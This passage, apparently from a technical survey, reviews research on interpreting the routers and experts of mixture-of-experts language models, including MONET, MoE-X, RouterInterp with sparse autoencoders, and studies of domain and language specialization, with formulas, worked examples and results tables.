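Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, went much further in number, with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate experts would take far too much memory, so they assemble each expert from two parts. In the simpler version, a layer holds 512 first matrices Uᵢ and 512 second matrices Vⱼ, and any pair makes an expert:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x)

where σ is the activation function and the constant terms are left out. This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts. The other version, MONET-VD, splits experts the other way, so that half of an expert's neurons come from one set and half from the other.

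The router scores the two sets of parts separately, each from one half of the hidden state, and multiplies the weights of an expert's parts to get the expert's weight. If two parts from the first set have weights 0.7 and 0.3, and two from the second set have weights 0.6 and 0.4, the four experts they form have weights 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. The router can't select the first and last of these experts without also selecting the two in between. Two extra training losses spread the load over the parts and push each token towards one confident choice. In an example from Park and colleagues' code documentation, between 11 and 102 experts were active for each token, so a full explanation of one token's routing would still be long.

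For comparison, Park and colleagues trained dense models with the LLaMA architecture on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of MONET-VD, the better of their two MONET versions, over eight tasks with no worked examples in the prompt (0-shot) and with five (5-shot).

| Parameters, dense / MONET | Dense, 0-shot | MONET, 0-shot | Dense, 5-shot | MONET, 5-shot |
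|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 55.0 |

MONET scores 0.6 to 1.7 points lower in all six comparisons, despite having slightly more parameters. The difference is small but too consistent to dismiss as noise.

Some of MONET's experts have narrow roles. One responds to the names of US states and another to chemical formulas. The token "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian". But Park and colleagues chose these examples and show only the highest-scoring tokens. They don't say what share of the 262,144 experts are as clear. The expert for "Bay Area" also responds strongly to "Water" in the names of water authorities. When they had a chat version of MONET describe its own experts, it described one that responds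 to the word "cartilage" as, among other things, a thin and transparent protective membrane.

Removing experts is a more systematic test. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. Each of the 14 subjects got 2.2% of the experts on average, and about two thirds of the experts had no subject. Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on exam questions in that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points (2.7 on average), and usually changed accuracy in other subjects less. For law the drop was only 0.8 points. A drop of five points is substantial, because models of this size score around 35% on these questions and guessing gives 25%.

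The results for programming languages are clearer. In a version of MONET trained on code, removing the experts for one language lowered the share of problems solved within 100 attempts by 9 to 31 points in that language, and by an average of less than 2 points in the other five. Removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text lowered the chance of a toxic continuation to provocative prompts from 93% to 77%, without reducing average benchmark accuracy.

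These tests support assigning roles to large groups of experts. The biology group contains 2.2% of the 262,144 experts in each layer, or almost 5,800, so a reader who learns that a token went to a biology expert doesn't know what distinguishes that expert from thousands of others.

### MoE-X, which labels neurons instead

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept eight experts, with two active, and tried to make the neurons inside them readable. Their model, MoE-X, relies on the fact that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward network in which most neurons are switched off. It changes the usual design in two ways. The experts use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the router gives higher scores to experts that will have few active neurons on the token.

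The router estimates how many of an expert's neurons would be active without running the expert. For each expert, it uses the mean and variance of the weights to predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neurons' inputs for this token. If these inputs follow a normal distribution, the share of neurons with a positive input is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with 2,048 neurons, μ = −1 and σ = 1 would have about 325 active neurons, or 16%. The same expert with μ = 0 would have 1,024, so the router would prefer an expert with μ = −1. Anyone can trace this score to the expert's weights, but it only estimates how many neurons would respond, not what subject the expert handles.

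Yang and colleagues tested the neurons in a model trained to predict chess moves, where they could check what the neurons detect against the actual board. To compute coverage, they took the best F1 score that any single neuron achieved in detecting each board property, then averaged these scores over many properties. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons' activity.

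| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| MONET, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| MONET-VD | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER (very many single-neuron experts) | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch Transformer, 8 experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, 8 experts | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The designs with the most experts scored below the dense model on both measures, even though one of them, MONET, was built to be interpretable. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because these designs build routing scores from two parts, which prevents experts from being chosen independently. The result is serious evidence against the idea that more experts are automatically easier to describe, but the test has limits. It measures hidden neurons, while Park and colleagues make their claims about experts. The two models with eight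 experts also have 16,384 neurons per layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model, so they have more chances to match each property well.

The new router improved reconstruction only slightly. An ordinary MoE model scored 0.734 on reconstruction. Using ReLU alone raised this to 0.829, using the router alone raised it to 0.740, and using both raised it to 0.840. ReLU also cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

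In language models trained on web text, MoE-X had no consistent cost compared with a Switch Transformer of the same size. These are perplexities on two of the four test texts:

| Model | OpenWebText | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (dense) | 22.83 | 49.89 |
| Switch, small | 18.36 | 45.22 |
| MoE-X, small | 19.42 | 43.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (dense) | 17.19 | 37.87 |
| Switch, medium | 15.43 | 35.41 |
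| MoE-X, medium | 14.78 | 35.01 |

The Switch model did better in five of the eight comparisons across four texts and two sizes. Both MoE designs beat GPT-2, but they use about 1.5 times as many parameters per token.

To test interpretability, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe 1,000 random neurons and then predict which texts would activate them. They compared MoE-X with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained after GPT-2 that rewrites each GPT-2 hidden state as a few active features. The descriptions were about as accurate for the small MoE-X as for the autoencoder, and more accurate for the medium MoE-X. MoE-X therefore makes it easier to say what happens inside an expert, but Yang and colleagues don't test whether anyone can predict which expert the router will choose.

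### Whether so many experts are worth having

Lasy and colleagues object that making routing interpretable by using very many experts takes more experts than is optimal under scaling laws for sparse models at a given amount of computation, or more than the best open models use. The objection applies to MONET and rank-1 experts but not to MoE-X. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that, in one study of scaling laws, results kept improving as experts were split into smaller pieces, up to 16 pieces per ordinary feed-forward network, the finest division tested. Splitting a network into single neurons is far outside that range, so we can't tell from the study whether the gains continue.

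One reason to expect a limit is that a linear router's work grows with the number of experts, even if the number that run stays the same. MONET avoids most of this work by scoring 1,024 parts instead of 262,144 experts. However, its software computes all the parts for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero, because this is faster on current hardware than computing only the selected ones. MONET therefore gives up the saving in computation that is the main advantage of an MoE model.

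A comparison with a dense model hides that loss of accuracy. Park and colleagues also list results for OLMoE after 100 billion training tokens, the same number used to train MONET. OLMoE uses 1.3 billion parameters per token and averages 50.2% on the eight tasks when given no worked examples, while the 1.4-billion-parameter MONET model averages 47.8%. The 2.4-point difference is only a rough estimate of the accuracy a developer would lose by choosing MONET over an ordinary MoE model with similar computation, because OLMoE stores 6.9 billion parameters and has a different training recipe.

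## Explaining the routers of existing models after training

Methods that explain a finished model don't change its parameters, so its perplexity stays the same. Giving up accuracy for a redesigned router therefore makes sense only if that router is easier to explain than an ordinary one examined after training. Explaining a finished model does require researchers to collect routing records, train additional networks and pay for language models to write descriptions.

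### What token counts could show

Early studies counted the tokens or kinds of text each expert received, with mixed results. According to Lasy and colleagues, ST-MoE (2022) found that the degree of specialization varied widely. The Mixtral paper (2024) compared text from different sources, such as scientific papers and code, and found little difference in which experts processed it. It concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. According to *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), OpenMoE (2024) found that tokens are matched to experts early in training and often without regard to context. By contrast, Herbst and colleagues credit OLMoE, among others, with finding experts for broad domains.

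Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If 5% of all tokens come from legal opinions but 10% of an expert's tokens do, the ratio is 2. A few experts had high ratios for computer code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1. The experts in this model therefore don't divide text by source, though they could divide it some other way.

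### One domain or many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues think earlier researchers struggled because they looked for one topic per expert. A layer has too few experts to give each narrow category its own, since medical text alone includes anatomy, diseases and procedures.

Under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, the categories that share an expert are related, so a phrase such as "medical text" could describe the expert. Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, the categories are mostly unrelated, so an accurate description has to be a list joined by "or".

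One argument for the superposed hypothesis is that features interfere less when they rarely occur together, as noted earlier. Suppose an expert represents two features as the directions (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.95), which are not quite at right angles. If both are present at strength 1, measuring the first gives 1.3 instead of 1. The average squared error is 0.09 times the share of tokens that contain both features, which is 0.018 if that share is 20% and 0.00009 if it is 0.1%. This favours putting unrelated features in the same expert.

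There are also reasons for related tokens to share an expert. They tend to have similar hidden states and therefore similar scores, and they may need similar processing, which an expert could learn once and reuse. The interference argument gives a reason for unrelated features to share an expert, but doesn't show that it outweighs the others.

The other argument is that load balancing can split each subject among many experts. Most sequences stay on one subject, so a small batch covers few subjects, and the model has to split them to spread the batch over all the experts. This argument is weak for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens, unless the balancing loss counts the load over smaller groups of tokens. Splitting subjects also doesn't force an expert to combine unrelated things, because the expert could still have a coherent role, such as processing the verbs from every subject.

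### Sparse autoencoders

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues needed a way to identify the features that affect each routing decision. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks mentioned earlier that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features:

z = TopK( A(x − b) + c )

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the hidden state, z lists the strength of each feature, A and D are matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. TopK keeps the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is b plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x. It doesn't assign meanings to the features, so researchers label each one afterwards by reading the text in which it is strongest.

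Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs for four layers of OLMoE, with 32,768 features each and 32 active per token. Training all four took about two hours on one graphics card. For gpt-oss-20b, they used existing SAEs for five layers, with 131,072 features and either 64 or 128 active per token.

They argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are especially suitable for explaining routers. An SAE describes the hidden state as a sum of directions, and a linear router's scores depend only on how far the hidden state extends in certain directions. However, these SAEs read the hidden state before the layer's attention step and the router reads it afterwards, so the SAE features can't represent anything that attention adds in that layer.

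The features predicted routing much better than the words did. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features to predict whether a token would go to that expert, and compared it with other prediction methods. The table gives F1 averaged over experts.

| Prediction based on | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
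| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest entries of the hidden state | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

Always answering "yes" would score 0.22, because an average expert in these models receives 12.5% of the tokens. Word lists are only slightly better than this baseline in the middle of gpt-oss-20b. They do better in layer 4, where predicting from the current token alone scores 0.472. The router's scores would predict every choice perfectly, so even the SAE features leave out a good deal of what determines routing.

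### Testing the two hypotheses

For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted its selection. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. On average, an expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

In their reading, the domain hypothesis predicts one cluster. If features were assigned at random to 50 clusters of equal size, the expected number would be

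50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6

The results are about two thirds of the way from one cluster to the random value, which clearly rules out experts with a single narrow specialty. The evidence against broad domains is weaker, because the 50 clusters are narrow enough that a domain such as medicine could easily span several. But real clusters differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance, so the experts may be closer to random than they appear.

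Lasy and colleagues report that their written descriptions predict routing at least partly, so a high count need not mean that the router lacks a pattern a person could understand.

Routing predictions improve when the classifier can use more features per token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 rose from 0.280 with one feature to 0.789 with 128. This shows that routing depends on many features at once, but those features could still be related. For example, the same pattern could appear if routing depended on twenty features that all describe medical text.

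### How RouterInterp writes a description

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues propose, starts by finding which features help an expert get selected. For each token, it calculates the expert's margin, which is its score minus the kth-highest score among the other experts. The margin is positive if the expert is among the top k. RouterInterp then estimates how much each active feature adds to it:

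contribution = strength × (feature direction · gradient of the margin)

In the earlier toy example, the hidden state was (2, 1), the router vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, −1), and the scores were 2, 1 and 0. With top-2 routing, expert 2's margin over expert 3 is 1 − 0 = 1, and the gradient of that margin is (0, 1) − (0.5, −1) = (−0.5, 2). Suppose the SAE features are A, with direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and B, with direction (0, 1) and strength 1. Feature A contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1 to the margin, and feature B contributes 1 × 2 = 2. Removing feature B would lower the margin from 1 to −1, and expert 3 would replace expert 2.

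In a real model the calculation is only approximate, partly because the SAE doesn't reproduce the hidden state exactly. RouterInterp averages each feature's positive contributions over the tokens the expert received and subtracts the same average over the tokens it didn't receive. It assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the top 45 features per expert.

For each of these features, it then collects two sets of passages in which the feature is active, one where the router selected the expert and one where it did not. If an expert receives opening brackets in Python function calls but not in ordinary prose, comparing the two sets should reveal the difference.

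Finally, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) reads the passages and writes one description of the expert, merging features that show the same pattern. For expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description lists words for injuries such as "bruised", code and other technical writing, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

### How much of routing the descriptions explain

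Lasy and colleagues scored the descriptions with the detection test described earlier, in which 15% of the passages are positive and always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.26. The table shows F1 averaged over layers.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

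RouterInterp also scored highest in each layer shown. To find out why, Lasy and colleagues tried simpler versions on gpt-oss-20b. Having a language model summarise the token list raised F1 from 0.30 to 0.35, and summarising pairs of neighbouring tokens gave 0.42. Showing the language model whole passages, without sorting them by feature, also gave 0.42.

Descriptions based on token pairs were too narrow and matched only 59% of the positive passages. Descriptions based on whole passages matched 81%, but only 30% of the passages they matched were positive. Sorting the passages by feature gave a better balance. The resulting descriptions matched 64% of the positive passages, and 47% of their matches were positive. The sorting therefore improves on what the language model achieves by itself.

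Even so, much of routing remains unexplained. Those averages mean that a typical description accepts about 20 of 100 test passages. Roughly 10 of these are among the 15 positive passages, and the other 10 or 11 are mistakes. The test is also lenient, as noted earlier, so predicting the route of every token would be harder.

Some errors may come from the scoring rather than the descriptions. In the human check described earlier, two people and the scoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged 150 passages for 25 experts. The two people agreed on 81% of the passages, compared with about 62% expected by chance, and each agreed with the model on about 86%. Because the two people disagreed on about a fifth of the passages, the descriptions must often be vague or the passages borderline.

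The quality of the SAEs may limit the method too. This table compares five layers of gpt-oss-20b, using the SAEs with 128 active features. The second column gives the share of the variation in hidden states that the SAE does not reproduce.

| Layer | Not reproduced | F1, classifier on features | F1, written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 0.569 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.702 | 0.509 |
| 12 | 13.7% | 0.730 | 0.456 |
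| 16 | 19.1% | 0.439 | 0.516 |
| 20 | 11.7% | 0.789 | 0.448 |

Layer 16 has the worst SAE, and its features predict routing least accurately. A classifier that used the largest entries of the hidden state did better there, scoring 0.559, so the SAE clearly loses information the router uses. But the written descriptions for layer 16 are among the best, and the worst are for layer 20, where the features predict routing best. The two F1 columns come from different tests, so their values can't be compared directly. Still, a better SAE might not lead to better descriptions if the main difficulty is putting 45 features into words.

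Longer descriptions help only slightly. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description and raised F1 by about 0.03. A description with many more features would be closer to a list than an explanation.

### The case that experts have a single role

Herbst and colleagues describe experts as narrow specialists in a task, and disagree that experts usually do unrelated things. One expert in layer 15 of OLMoE is active in mathematical formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and promotes closing brackets. Another, in layer 1, helps complete chemical names such as "glutamine". A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

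A language model writes a one-sentence label for each expert. It reads the 20 passages where the expert's output, multiplied by its routing weight, is largest, along with the three tokens the expert promotes most at its peak. The labels cover every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

Lasy and colleagues got much lower scores with the same method. Their test has a smaller share of positive passages and stricter scoring. It also uses any passage with a token routed to the expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues tested labels on passages where the expert was most active. On OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero on the harder test.

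The two teams therefore measured different things. A label can correctly describe what an expert does when its effect is largest, yet fail to describe most of the tokens that expert receives.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on new text. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they had a language model write 20 sentences based only on the expert's label. Each sentence has a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the last "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. In most cases, the expert was its layer's largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight.

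The result for the largest contributor is good evidence that the labels identify something real. The top-eight result is weaker evidence, since OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer and being in the top eight means little more than being selected. On sentences written for other experts, the expert didn't run in 80% of cases. Herbst and colleagues count this as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, since an average OLMoE expert doesn't run on 87.5% of tokens. Because every test sentence was based on a label, the test couldn't reveal any other roles the expert might have.

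Their argument that late experts are task specialists rather than domain specialists has a similar weakness. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. The difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters, which they take as a sign that the experts specialise in narrow tasks. But merging clusters can never increase this measure. An expert that promotes "two" in a layer that promotes "two" and "three" equally looks specialised if the words are in separate clusters, but not if both are under "numbers". The larger clusters weren't exact mergers of the smaller ones, but smaller clusters would still tend to give higher values for almost any expert.

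### A group of experts that serves every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that much of routing doesn't depend on the subject of the text. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains. In each layer, they found one to five experts that ranked near the top in nearly every domain. These experts, which they call a standing committee, received up to 70% of the total routing weight.

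This finding depends heavily on which token was measured. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each text, and multiple-choice prompts probably end similarly whatever their subject. The Gini coefficient, which they used to measure concentration, supports this explanation. It would equal 1 − k/N if the same k of N experts always ran with equal weight.

| Model | Same experts every time | Measured |
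|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.938 | 0.947 |

Averaged over all the questions, routing was about as concentrated as it would be for a single token. Models trained to balance their load are very unlikely to route ordinary text that narrowly. The committees may therefore mostly show which experts process the end of a prompt.

As a check, Wang, Xu and colleagues applied the same procedure to DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found small committees, which received 12% to 66% of the routing weight. But across the 14 layers they list, only eight of the 28 committee members were also in the MMLU committee for the same layer. That overlap is well above chance, so some experts do seem to be widely used, but most of the members change with the text.

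They also blocked the committee in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and more than a third of the questions got no answer. These experts matter for this task, but the test can't show that they matter more than others because, as Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't compare this with blocking random or equally busy experts.

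### Experts for languages

Bandarkar and colleagues found strong specialization by language in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and Phi-3.5-MoE. They used translations of the same passages, so differences in topic couldn't explain the results. For each passage, they averaged the routing weights over all tokens and compared this average with the English version's.

Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle, although OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, showed this pattern for only a few languages. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in comparisons of English, Chinese and Arabic. The models understood a language better when its routing in the middle layers was closer to that of English. In those layers of OLMoE, reading-comprehension accuracy and the difference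 in routing from English had a correlation of −0.80 to −0.95.

Bandarkar and colleagues then looked for experts that ran much more often on one kind of text than on general English. When they required a difference of at least 30 percentage points, no expert for another language was also an expert for mathematics or medicine. That threshold is high, so experts with weaker preferences could still serve both roles.

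An intervention gives better evidence that the shared middle layers matter. For problems in ten languages other than English, it raised the scores of the experts that each model used most for mathematics in English. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle layers lowered accuracy. The gains are small and the best settings differed between models, but the results suggest that the models don't always use their mathematics experts when the problem is in another language.

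### Do these findings conflict?

Most of them can be true together, because an expert can be important for a domain that makes up very little of its input. Suppose 1% of all tokens are Spanish, and an expert runs on 50% of Spanish tokens and 10% of the rest. Someone measuring routing by language would call it a Spanish expert, but Spanish makes up only 0.5/(0.5 + 9.9), or about 5%, of the tokens it receives. "Spanish text" would therefore be a poor description of when it runs, a point Lasy and colleagues make about experts of this kind.

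In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar combination by examining neurons inside the experts of six models. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on mathematics, medicine, code, chat and Chinese text, and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%.

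The neurons important to only one kind of text were unevenly spread over the experts. For a typical kind, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of these neurons. The router sent more of that text to those experts, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. Yet experts usually contained neurons for several kinds of text. Part of the link between these neurons and routing comes from how a neuron's contribution is measured, since the measure includes its expert's routing weight. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the link weakened but didn't disappear.

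Part of the disagreement between Lasy and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues remains. On OLMoE, which both examined, the evidence favours Lasy and colleagues, since the single-role labels predicted routing barely better than always answering "yes". But Herbst and colleagues got their best scores on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, and Lasy and colleagues tested only OLMoE, with 64, and gpt-oss-20b, with 32. Experts may have fewer unrelated roles when a model has more experts per layer, and running the stricter test on Qwen3 would help settle the question.

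### Applying the same methods to redesigned routers

Neither Lasy and colleagues nor Herbst and colleagues wrote descriptions for a model with a cosine or prototype router. RouterInterp could be applied to both kinds of router. For an unprojected cosine router, the margin can be calculated in the same way once the router vectors are rescaled to length 1. In the K-Means router, the margin also depends on the biases, and no feature of the token can explain the biases' contribution.

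Scores from different models would not be directly comparable if the share of positives differed. An average expert receives 12.5% of tokens in gpt-oss-20b but 1.6% in Ternovtsii and Bilak's matched models. A direct comparison would also require equally good SAEs.

Ahrac and colleagues' K-Means model and their linear model with the bias rule would make a suitable pair because they have the same number of experts and the same training data.
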